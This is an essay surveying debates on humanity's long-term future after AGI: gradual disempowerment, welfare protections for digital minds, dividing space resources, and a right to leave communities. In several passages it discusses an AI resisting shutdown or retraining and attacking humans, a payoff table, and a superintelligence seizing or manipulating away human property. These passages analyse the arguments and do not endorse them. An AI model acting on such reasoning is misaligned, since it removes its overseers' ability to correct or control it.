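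Finneron-Burns replies with Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the cosmic point of view, it may not matter whether humans or machines write symphonies, but humans can still care about their own kind. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and counts replacement by AI as extinction. Kinship seems a good enough reason for humans to preserve humanity, but it is a weaker reason for restricting digital minds that feel an equal kinship with each other.

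### Survival without control

A species clause and a living-people clause could both hold forever while humans lost all influence over their society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without an AI coup. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. That need disappears as AI takes over those roles. Competition then rewards firms and governments that rely less on humans, and each change makes the next one easier. For instance, AI companies that dominate the economy can pay for lobbying and shape the culture in which voters form their opinions.

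Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans lose influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure their basic needs. Suppose humans and AI systems each direct half of an economy, and the human half grows by 3 per cent a year while the AI half grows by 30 per cent. After twenty years, humans have 80 per cent more than they started with but direct less than 1 per cent of the total. As a contributor to the LessWrong debate *Alignment and succession* points out, this can happen without anyone violating property rights.

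Goldstein and Salib think that democracies would respond long before then. Voters do not want to starve, and if AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxes could prevent starvation, but say that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Goldstein and Salib trace this claim to research on rentier states, such as the oil-funded Gulf monarchies. They point out that Hazem Beblawi's classic account applies to states that draw their income mainly from abroad and need few citizens to collect it. A state that taxes privately owned AI depends on the owners, who can refuse to pay or shut down production. Norway has enormous oil revenues and still responds to voters.

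Goldstein and Salib also doubt that the economy would stop serving human wants. Governments can transfer any share of wealth to ordinary people, who would remain the main customers. Human labour might even keep its value. If every AI were busy with more valuable work, employers would hire people for the less valuable jobs. Goldstein and Salib admit that this argument fails if AI and human life compete for scarce inputs, such as energy or land.

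The correction about rentier states is good, but how much it helps depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib list several possibilities, from one government-owned system to billions of AI agents that own themselves. In the first case, the state hardly needs its citizens' money, and in the last, it depends on taxes paid by AIs. If a single private company owned everything, they say, voters could expropriate it. That works only if soldiers and police, or the machines that replace them, still obey the winner of an election. Norway was a democracy for decades before it found oil, so its example suggests that institutions need to be in place before the money arrives. This gives some support to fixing some guarantees early, which Goldstein and Salib might not welcome.

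*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. A society in which most people were losing their income and influence might not be stable enough to keep building data centres. This makes a smooth decline less certain, although an interrupted one could still end with humans out of power.

Some people would reject a control clause even if the danger were real. An essay in Forethought's newsletter defends handing many decisions to AIs. It argues that digital minds could outnumber humans by billions to one, so keeping humans in charge might disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. It also suggests a compromise in which humans keep nearby resources and take part in the decisions they care about most.

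### A narrow clause or a broad one

The species clause is the easiest to verify, because an enforcer only has to count people. The drafters would still have to choose a minimum population, and a low one would be met even if the only humans left were a few thousand on a reserve. If people chose to have so few children that the population fell below the minimum, the enforcer would have to pressure them to have more, or grow children from stored cells and raise them without parents. Both seem worse than the voluntary decline they would prevent.

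A clause protecting living people never interferes with such choices, and investigators can usually tell whether somebody has killed or coerced another person. But if it covered only people alive at the signing, it would lapse when the last of them died. The drafters could extend it to everyone alive at any time, and could also require that people who want to remain biological and raise children have somewhere to do so. With these changes, the clause would prohibit imposed extinction and permit voluntary extinction, but it would not help humans who live comfortably but have no power.

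The lineage and control clauses cover more and are harder to check. To enforce a lineage clause, an AI would have to judge whether each large change in values was legitimate, and it could end up forbidding people to change their minds. A control clause needs some measure of influence. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the combined vote share of AIs as one possible constitutional rule, which a court could easily check. But if humans held 60 per cent of the votes and always voted as their AI advisers recommended, the cap would make little difference. Forbidding them to follow that advice would restrict the people the clause was supposed to empower.

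Even the permissive version of the living-people clause requires some of these judgements. If AI firms outbid people for land and energy, someone might become digital because she could no longer afford food. The enforcer would have to decide whether her choice was voluntary, and could not do so by counting killings.

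## What should a floor guarantee to digital minds, and would a ban on extreme suffering be enough?

Someone who gives up her body to run on a computer depends completely on whoever controls the computer, who can pause, edit, copy or hurt her without anyone outside finding out. An AI that can feel is in this position from the start. Each of the earlier proposals to use AI to enforce permanent rules includes some ban on torture or extreme suffering.

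The moral case for the ban needs few assumptions. Agony is bad for whoever experiences it, and people can pursue nearly any idea of a good life without inflicting it. Even philosophers who see no moral reason to create happy people often see a strong reason not to create miserable ones. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) conclude in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that any consensus policy should include limits on the efficient production of misery, even if humans have to give something up.

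Digital minds could suffer far more than humans because computers can speed up and copy an experience. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. If a mind in agony ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, and a million copies of it ran at once, a single day would contain about 2.7 million years of suffering. This total counts each copy's experience separately, in line with Bostrom and Shulman's view in *Propositions* that running a program twice produces twice as much experience. If identical copies share one experience, the day would still contain about 2.7 years of suffering.

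The suffering could also be more intense than any human has felt, because engineers could make both pain and pleasure stronger than evolution did. Evolution would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, since an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much.

Digital minds could also suffer without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman worry about "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings inside its own mind and abuses them. This could happen by accident. A digital actor might play a tortured prisoner without suffering itself, but if it does so by building a detailed model of the prisoner, the model might suffer. A ban that covered such cases would be hard to enforce without some inspection of private computers.

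### Protections from thin to thick

Forethought's nightwatchman would stop only astronomical suffering, so it would allow a colony to torture a thousand minds. A floor could set a lower threshold, but it would still need a workable definition of torture.

The most minimal protection forbids creating a digital mind that is likely to be miserable. Bostrom and Shulman want governments to regulate the creation of digital minds because a firm that makes them for profit may lack the sympathy that restrains most parents. Designers should aim for minds that spend nearly all their time above the point at which experience is neutral, and no time far below it. Meeting this standard requires predicting what a mind will experience and working out where the neutral point is for an unfamiliar kind of mind. A ban on torture adds protection for minds that already exist, including happy ones whose owners become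 cruel.

Neither rule would stop an owner from working a contented mind forever without pay. Bostrom and Shulman's consent rule might prevent this, but not if the developer had engineered the mind to agree. The essay *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that the problem is deeper than they acknowledge. Suppose a Senate campaign trains AIs to argue for its candidate on social media, and they keep posting after he loses. If training rewarded only persuasive posts, silence might feel to these AIs the way suffocation feels to a human. The essay argues that free speech is the wrong concept for this dilemma. It also rejects exploitation, because the AIs badly want to do the job, and concludes that the mistake was to create minds with that desire.

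In a reply, a writer who appears to be Bostrom or Shulman grants that analogies with human affairs may work poorly here, but doubts that reasoning from first principles is any safer. The example still shows that a consent clause alone can do little when the maker chooses what a mind wants. Protection then depends mostly on the rule about which minds anyone may create. Consent means more for an emulated human, because nobody designed that person's desires for the job.

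A mind that agrees to its work may still object to being deleted when a better version comes out. If a firm ran a million minds and replaced them all every month, twelve million would end each year, all psychologically mature and able to live much longer. Guaranteeing every copy the hardware to keep running permanently would be very expensive, but storage is cheap. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers spend about 0.1 per cent of an AI's running costs on preserving its state, so that somebody could revive it later. They also suggest protecting minds from unwanted alteration by letting a saved earlier version observe the effects of a change and veto it.

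Property, contracts and votes are the thickest protections. They give digital minds power of their own, so they also affect humans the most.

### Trade and the risk of war

The case for economic rights need not assume that AIs feel anything. Salib and Goldstein, who also defend liberal institutions for the far future, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026) that such rights would protect people. They start with a company that owns an AI whose goals differ somewhat from the company's. The company will want to shut the AI down or retrain it, with the support of the law and governments. The AI can achieve more of its goals by preventing this, and because governments would side with the company, it has a reason to disable humans in general.

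Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, with payoffs chosen for illustration.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst.

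Welfare rights alone do not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the law forbids deleting AIs but still lets owners work them all day. In the model, an AI that submits now gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The resulting peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI still needs at least 1,000 to submit and humans still need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement. Together they need 4,000, one point more than there is to share. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep a promise that costs them money.

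Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Courts enforce small bargains every day, but they could not enforce a treaty against wiping out the other side, because no court would survive the breach. In the model, each bargain earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 bargains, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking.

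The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, all future trade is worth 3,000, so attacking is the better choice. With one trade a day, the limit is about 20 per cent a year. A patient AI's discount rate could easily be lower than that, unless the AI saw a substantial yearly chance that humans would repeal its rights, which would count as part of the discount. So the rights would deter an attack only if the AI expected them to last.

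This gives some support to an economic clause in a floor, but the argument only covers AIs of moderate power. An AI that could defeat humanity without losing anything would gain little from trade, and any AI would have less reason to trade if human labour and resources stopped being useful to it. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and they oppose giving AIs rights to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their activities private. Their argument also doesn't help a mind that has nothing to sell, such as the prisoner inside the actor's head, who cannot sign a contract and would still need the ban on torture.

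They take no firm position on whether digital minds should have votes. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, and governments seldom tax these groups so heavily that the contracts become worthless.

### One mind, a million copies

Imagine a self-governing city of 500,000 people that pays every resident $20,000 a year from a $10 billion fund. One digital resident copies itself a million times. If every resident has one vote, the copies now have two-thirds of the votes and can rewrite the city's property laws. Even if they leave the laws alone, the payment falls to about $6,700. If nine more minds do the same, it falls to about $950, which might be enough for a digital mind to live comfortably but is too little for a human to survive on.

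Paying according to benefit is worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a shortage in which the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life. A fund designed to sustain as much life as possible would then spend nothing on humans.

Limits on copying digital minds can be consistent with Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that a mind's material does not affect its moral status. Such limits might look like prejudice against machines, but equal status does not always require equal treatment. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely limit births, or the welfare system would soon be bankrupt. If limiting births would be fair to humans in that case, limiting copies can be fair to digital minds.

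The table applies their three suggested repairs to the city.

| Repair | Votes | Income | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators post a bond to cover each copy's needs | A rich mind can still buy a majority | The copies need no public money | Only the wealthy can reproduce |
| A quota, here 5,000 new minds a year | Digital newcomers take a century to match the humans | The payment shrinks slowly | Somebody must hand out permits and find secret copies |
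| A creator shares one vote with its copies | The original and its million copies have one vote between them | No effect, unless they share one payment too | Copies stay almost voteless even after they become different people |

A bond protects the budget but lets people buy political power. At $10,000 a copy, a majority in this city would cost about $5 billion. Vote-sharing removes the political incentive to copy, but a mind could try to evade the rule by making a million slightly different minds that all agree with it. Vote-sharing also becomes less fair over time, because a million copies would still share one vote after fifty years of living as separate individuals. The city could combine these solutions by requiring a bond for every copy and granting full votes only as fast as the quota allows.

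Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the rights of humans. This might be the most stable arrangement, but it would mean engineering the consent of a whole electorate, and they acknowledge that people would be uneasy about shaping children's loyalties so precisely.

### Evidence, laboratories and legislatures

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI can suffer. Some theories of consciousness focus on how information flows through a system, others on having a body or on quantum effects in the brain, and some philosophers think consciousness is an illusion. Behaviour is also hard to interpret. Bostrom and Shulman describe a simple learning agent in a virtual body, with sensors that reduce its reward when the body is damaged. It could learn to cradle an injured limb and seek out virtual painkillers, and so meet the behavioural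 criteria that scientists use to identify pain in animals. The agent might feel pain, or the criteria might only work for animals.

An AI's statements are weak evidence of whether it feels anything. Language models learn from human writing how people describe their feelings, and in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill expects companies to train AIs not to ask for rights so that the companies can keep owning them. Writing about models such as GPT-3, Bostrom and Shulman judged that AI had at most a rudimentary ability to think abstractly and plan for the long term. That is no longer true, but greater intelligence does not show that a system feels anything.

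Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. They add that even a conscious one would not be a person, because personhood requires a unified subject whose experience lasts over time, and today's AI systems are more like swarms. This is a reasonable argument against giving such a system a vote, but a much weaker one against protecting it from pain, since pain can be terrible without lasting long or belonging to a stable personality.

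The AI company Anthropic has hired staff to work on AI welfare and describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain". In August 2025 it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. That November it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which is close to the storage that Bostrom and Shulman recommend. The company could end any of these voluntary measures.

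American state legislatures have mostly taken the opposite approach. At least nine have considered or passed laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's legislature had passed one by April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). In November, Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states that explicitly ban AI personhood.

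Many sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood are mainly concerned with human responsibility. The Ohio bill is meant to stop people from blaming their AI for what they do with it (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). James (2026) reported in September that a Kentucky legislator gave a similar reason for her bill (*Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The Oklahoma sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). Delaware, by contrast, is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run entirely by itself.

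Denying AI legal personhood need not prevent a ban on cruelty to it. Animals are not legal persons, and the law still punishes people who torment them. A statute declaring AI incapable of consciousness is a bigger obstacle, because it denies that there is anyone to protect.

### Precaution in both directions

Hoel and Aguirre believe that giving AI almost any right would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. They are especially worried about machine-run companies, which could acquire many of the powers of a person without any legislature deciding to grant them. They would require AI systems to be registered, to be under human control, and to make decisions that can be read in court. They also recommend "qualiaphobic" neural networks, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. If engineers could build such networks, that would prevent a great deal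 of suffering, so even people who reject all AI rights can support the most minimal guarantees on the list.

Defenders of protection reply that it is too risky to assume AIs cannot feel. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is suffering, and a company runs a million copies, the expected number of victims is 10,000. Protecting software that feels nothing wastes only some money and computing power. This reasoning is a good argument for banning cruelty but a poor one for giving AIs the vote. If a million unfeeling copies outvoted the humans in a city, the humans would lose power to systems that have no interests, and might never get it back.

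MacAskill warns that giving AIs too many rights too soon could make it easier for them to escape human control. But judging by humanity's record, he thinks people are more likely to take digital minds' claims too lightly. He also expects almost all future beings to be digital, so a permanent mistake would affect nearly everyone who ever lives. He recommends that laws about AI rights expire, perhaps after twenty years or a set amount of computation, unless legislators renew them. The Regulatory Review objects that the new state laws close the question permanently. Legislatures can still repeal them, but by the time they consider doing so, many people may depend on owning AIs.

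Rules about votes and property are better suited to an expiry date than a ban on torture is. A legislature that wrongly denied a mind a vote can grant it one thirty years later, provided somebody stored the mind, but it cannot undo thirty years of extreme suffering. This is a reason to make the bans on torture and on creating miserable minds permanent early, along with a duty to store minds instead of erasing them, while leaving political rights open to revision.

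## How much of the future should be guaranteed to people alive now?

Unlike a ban on torture, which takes almost nothing from other people, a guaranteed share of resources leaves less for everyone outside the guarantee, so its drafters have to decide how large it should be. Bostrom and Shulman compare three policies for dividing resources. Policy A gives everything to humans. Policy B gives everything to "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same energy and matter. Policy C gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

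A total utilitarian, who adds up welfare, likes B best and thinks C is about 99.99 per cent as good. Someone who cares only about humans likes A best. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that this person might find C more than 90 per cent as desirable as A, because even a ten-thousandth of the reachable universe would make every human astronomically rich.

The 90 per cent is a guess, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that every tenfold increase in the energy a person can use makes her better off by the same amount. By one estimate, the reachable universe contains as much ordinary matter as 20 billion Milky Ways. An equal share of the starlight from that much matter would be about 10³⁴ times the power an average person uses today, or 34 tenfold steps. Policy C provides 30 of those steps, which is 88 per cent.

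So C is a good bargain if the two sides would otherwise fight over A and B. If each side thinks its opponent's favourite policy is worthless, the human-centred side should accept C unless its chance of winning is above 90 per cent, and the utilitarians should accept it unless theirs is above 99.99 per cent. At most one side can be right to be that confident. Total utilitarians also don't mind where or when well-being occurs, so they could take distant galaxies and leave the nearby ones to humans.

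The bargain fails for anyone whose aims always need more resources. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with her own religion, or to live for as many years as physics allows, gets only a ten-thousandth as much from C as from A.

### Three minimum levels

Bostrom and Shulman set out three minimum levels of guarantee, and they think the case for each is weaker than the case for the one before. The first is a fantastically good life for each person, including the option to become posthuman. The second is a quadrillionth of accessible resources for each person, assuming that no aliens have a claim. The third gives present-day humanity control of a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, such as 10 per cent, with broad distribution.

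The table shows what these amounts mean for 8 billion people, assuming equal division and 100 billion stars in each of 20 billion galaxies.

| Guarantee | Humanity's share | Each person's share | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quadrillionth each | 0.0008% | 1 part in a quadrillion | 2 million |
| Policy C | 0.01% | 1.25 parts in 100 trillion | 25 million |
| 10 per cent for humanity | 10% | 1.25 parts in 100 billion | 25 billion |

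The table has no row for the fantastically good life because it is a standard of living, not a fraction. It would probably require much less than two million stars, but an enforcer would have to decide what counts as fantastic. A quadrillionth is easier to check and would take very little from the other claimants. The 10 per cent share would take 12,500 times as much from them and give its owners a good deal of power over everyone else.

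Some people would guarantee as little as possible. The forum commenter UmamiCuboid would prefer to leave the decision to a clearly aligned superintelligence, but accepts that this may not be politically feasible. Supporters of this approach might have to promise part of the universe to people alive now. UmamiCuboid doesn't know how large that part would be, but would be surprised if it were the whole universe.

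### The dead, animals and AIs

People who have died may have a claim too. The living could carry out their wishes, promote their values or build more or less accurate replicas of the dead. Bostrom and Shulman think it possible that past generations should count as equal beneficiaries, and very plausible that they should get at least some share, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's allocation.

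Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Equal treatment would give the dead 93 per cent of humanity's share and cut each living person's part to about a fifteenth of what it would otherwise be. Giving the dead 1 per cent would barely affect the living. In both cases, a trustee would have to guess what most of the dead wanted, since they left no record, and might assume they wanted the same things as the trustee.

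Bostrom and Shulman say that society should help nonhuman animals but suggest no figure. Animals would also need trustees, though it is easier to find out what they need than what people who died centuries ago would have wanted done with resources in space.

Policy C gives nearly everything to minds that don't exist yet. People who hold person-affecting views may see no reason to do this, because they think failing to create a mind wrongs nobody. AIs that exist during the transition have a more ordinary claim. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society may owe compensation to misaligned AIs for the restrictions it placed on them, and to aligned ones for the benefits they provided. Storing these early systems would let developers compensate them after the danger has passed.

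### Ways of dividing things up

In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler made one of the earliest proposals, that on a chosen day every living person would receive an equal, permanent and transferable share of all unclaimed resources in space. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann defend this "Inheritance Day" in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* as a way to keep the economy serving human wants. They argue that once AGI makes people's skills worthless, people will need capital to trade with. Taking capital from its present owners provokes resistance, but most of space has no owner. Empty land has traditionally gone to whoever gets there first and occupies it, which wastes resources on the race.

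Drexler would distribute shares only once. Parents would provide for their children out of their own shares, so a couple with ten children would leave less to each than a couple with one child would. According to a Foresight Institute discussion of resource dividends, the headcount would have to be instantaneous, because otherwise people would have children or migrate to collect more.

Peterson and colleagues would put most of each person's share in trust and release it gradually, as rich parents do for young heirs, because nobody has experience managing such property. People could trade the rest immediately. They admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share. Two people can divide a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but no practical method exists for billions of people who disagree about how much a distant galaxy is worth.

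In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, people receive claims on space resources that they can trade for assets on Earth. UmamiCuboid puts the expected value of each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies. The plan's supplement on space considers making people wait before they sell, and also considers distributing 10 per cent of resources immediately, 10 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after a millennium, and so on. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept all this out of the main text because it worried that a discussion of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

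A more local scheme would entitle everyone to an equal fraction of the Sun's output. With nine billion people, each would get about 42,000 terawatts, more than 2,000 times what all of humanity uses now. A company whose solar panels collected more than its owners' fractions would have to rent the rest. People would set their own prices in a public database, and the state would match each company with the cheapest fraction available. Cheating would be hard because solar panels are difficult to hide. But sunlight in space is not yet scarce, so charging rent for it now would only discourage the first companies to build there. Each birth would also shrink everyone's fraction, so the scheme would need limits on copying digital minds.

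People who lose their jobs to AI will need an income long before anyone can rent out sunlight. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that produces the income. Under a universal basic income, citizens get cash, but they can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, so the state keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives the shares directly to citizens. Universal basic services are somewhat different, since the government provides things like food and housing instead of cash.

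At the extreme, each citizen would own some equipment that they could shut down or even destroy with a kill switch. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and mention it mainly to illustrate the principle. Democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because workers could strike. When robots do all the work, switching off a robot might be the closest substitute for a strike. Trammell and Ho also say this reasoning may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly.

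Anyone with a basic income could buy shares with it, so it is not obvious that the state should hand out capital. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to do so. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by the richest, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect people from the state. And a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

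*AI 2040* also includes a citizen's dividend, which is pegged to computing power because the prices of most other goods collapse. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

| Design | What a person owns | Can she sell it? | What newcomers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance Day | An equal share of unclaimed space | Yes, but a trust releases most of it slowly | Whatever their parents give them |
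| *AI 2040* claims | Claims on space resources | Yes, perhaps after a wait | Gifts, purchases, or part of a later distribution |
| The Sun's output | An equal fraction of the energy | She can rent it out | An equal fraction, which shrinks everyone else's |
| Basic income | A right to regular payments | The state may stop her borrowing against it | The same payment, at a growing total cost |
| Basic services | No asset, only access to services | No | The same services |
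| Sovereign wealth fund | No asset of her own, since the state owns the fund | No | Dividends or services from the same fund |
| Basic capital | Shares in companies | Yes, unless the state restricts sales | Nothing, unless the state makes new grants |

### Should people be able to sell their shares?

The sharpest dispute about *AI 2040* concerns what happens after people start trading. In July 2026, a critic of its epilogue objected that people who were rich before AGI could buy up other people's galaxies and keep them forever, leaving a permanent underclass, even if its members were rich by today's standards. The critic would still be grateful for this future, which is better than at least 95 per cent of the outcomes they expect.

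The critic accepts that people soon tire of bigger mansions, but argues that length of life is different. A mind needs usable energy to keep running, so the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. If that is right, unequal shares of galaxies would mean unequal lifespans. This would also undermine policy C, which looks good to humans only if extra resources soon stop mattering much to them. Many people might feel that a trillion years of life is not a thousand times better than a billion, but it is hard to decide that for someone else.

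The critic also worries that before AGI arrives, people who expect their holdings to become permanent will have reason to grab as much as they can and to oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains.

One of the critic's remedies is to make shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell a share, pledge it as collateral or lease it for a thousand years. The law already contains similar rules. Americans cannot assign their Social Security benefits to somebody else, most countries forbid the sale of organs, and nobody can sell herself into slavery. Russia's experience in the 1990s illustrates the risk of letting people sell their shares. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy.

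UmamiCuboid doubts that this would happen with galaxies, because there may not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. That is true only if sellers demand a high price. If buyers spent all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, on 20 billion galaxies, they would pay $25,000 per galaxy. If they spent 1 per cent of that on half the world's claims, each of four billion sellers would get $1,250 for two and a half galaxies. Many people might accept. Such a low price would also be risky for buyers, since a later government could call the sale unfair and cancel it.

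The comparison with Russia is imperfect, because many Russians sold their vouchers during severe inflation, when they needed the cash. Someone with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would be under less pressure. She would still know far less about the value of a galaxy than a buyer with superintelligent advisers, and a waiting period would help only if she could get equally good advice. Peterson and colleagues prefer to cite Poland, which put competing investment funds between 27 million voucher holders and the privatised companies. Professional managers can make better decisions about a company, but they don't stop anyone from selling a voucher for too little.

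The case for free trade begins with the Coase theorem, which holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will lead to an efficient use of resources regardless of who owned them first. Someone who has no use for a galaxy a billion light-years away could exchange it for something closer to home. Total utilitarians would be natural buyers, since they don't care about distance or delay. Trades like these could produce an outcome much like policy C, and a complete ban on sales would prevent them. The critic replies that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, even if only to mine it and send the output to Earth. That might work for a nearby star, but a shipment from the distant galaxy would take more than a billion years to arrive.

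Goldstein and Salib credit property rights and freedom of contract with making industrial growth possible, and they add that inequality is lower today than in Marx's time. But taxes and welfare states caused part of that decline, and a permanent title to a galaxy might exempt it from all future taxes.

The critic's other remedy is to leave most resources unassigned. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through a competition or civic process. No probe could reach the second shell for a thousand years, so little would be lost by waiting, and people could correct the mistakes of one round in the next. The main danger is that the winners of the first round would use their wealth to control the later ones.

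A floor could combine these ideas by making a quadrillionth of all resources inalienable for each person, allowing trade in anything else people receive, and leaving most of space unassigned. The ban on sales would cover only 0.0008 per cent of all resources, so it would block few useful trades. This would not satisfy someone who cares about relative lifespans, because a person with two million stars would still die long before a person with a galaxy. But it would prevent anyone from losing everything in one bad sale, and it would not require people now alive to decide who owns the rest.

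### Would property rights survive?

Nobody currently has clear authority to grant property titles in space. The Moon Agreement calls the Moon the heritage of all mankind and requires an international regime to share its resources. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that this could allow redistribution between countries that can reach space and those that cannot. The United States, Russia and China never joined the agreement. In November 2026, President Trump asserted an American right to settle the solar system under US law, as Dinner reported in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026).

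The essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that the whole discussion is naive. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they last only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligence that could keep the universe for itself would have little reason to give it to humans because they held shares. Many such AIs might respect one another's property but not ours. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could probably persuade people to sign away everything they owned.

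Scott Alexander replied that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything, but that an aligned one might well preserve property. Companies now train AIs to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users and obey the law. If that approach succeeds, today's institutions could evolve gradually, and money could keep its value. A chief executive who wanted the AI to be personally loyal instead would need help from many colleagues, any of whom could alert the government. Others answered that AIs do not reliably follow their specifications even now, and that a whole company could conspire against the public more easily than one executive could conspire against the company.

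Alexander claimed only that property might survive, and his reply shows that it might. The objection still matters for a floor, because a guaranteed share is worth nothing without an enforcer. For property in other galaxies, the enforcer would probably be something like the nightwatchman that Forethought proposes for every star system.

*On Owning Galaxies* also argues that an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took over. This is a good objection to letting people turn shares in AI companies into permanent ownership of galaxies, but it is much weaker against an equal minimum for everyone, since such an AI would have its own reasons to provide that minimum.

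## Does a right to leave protect people, and what would make it real?

Someone could own two million stars and still live in a community that decides what she reads and whom she marries. Nozick's remedy was to let the community keep its rules but guarantee that she can leave. If everyone can leave, communities need to agree on very little else.

In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that nearly all utopians could accept this arrangement. Some only want their own kind of community to exist somewhere. Others hope the whole world will join, but only through persuasion. Only those who would force everyone into a single pattern have a reason to object. Even if one kind of community were best for everybody, Nozick thinks nobody could design it in advance. He thinks it would be better to let many groups try their ideas and let people abandon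 the failures. Unlike biological evolution, this process can easily bring back a rejected pattern when conditions change.

### Competition for members

Nozick expects communities to compete for members as firms compete for workers. Suppose a woman's presence is worth $100,000 a year to each of several communities. If hers gives her only $60,000 in benefits, another would gain by offering $70,000, and the bidding would continue until she got nearly the full $100,000. Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) that if workers can get a free ticket to the communally owned factory on the next island, their employers will probably have to let them unionise.

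The bidding protects her less if she would lose a lot by leaving. If losing her friends, property and familiar surroundings would be as bad for her as losing $30,000 a year, her community can keep her for a little over $70,000. Alexander himself doubts that many people would move. Americans can choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, and moving takes little more than a car and a rented room. Yet few of them move for political reasons, and the freedom to move has not made the states more alike or less ideological.

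Competition also does nothing for people whom no community wants. Nozick accepts that no association will admit someone who takes more than he gives. An old man who needs $40,000 of care a year and contributes $10,000 will get no offers, and his neighbours might welcome his departure. AGI could put almost everyone in his position as far as work is concerned. People might still value each other's company, but that would help likeable people more than difficult ones. A guaranteed share of resources would do more if people could take it with them, because a community that drove someone away would also lose that person's income.

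### Kukathas and Okin

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks freedom of association, with freedom to leave, is nearly all that a liberal society has to guarantee. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that Kukathas pictures associations as islands and society as the sea between them. Each association makes its own rules and can enforce them on its members. Those who won't comply leave, or the others exclude them. Freedom of association has value even for people who care nothing for freedom, since it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose them. Kukathas would give illiberal groups no subsidies or special privileges, but he wants outsiders to leave them alone. On his view, a member is free to leave as long as nobody stops her, even if she would lose a great deal by going.

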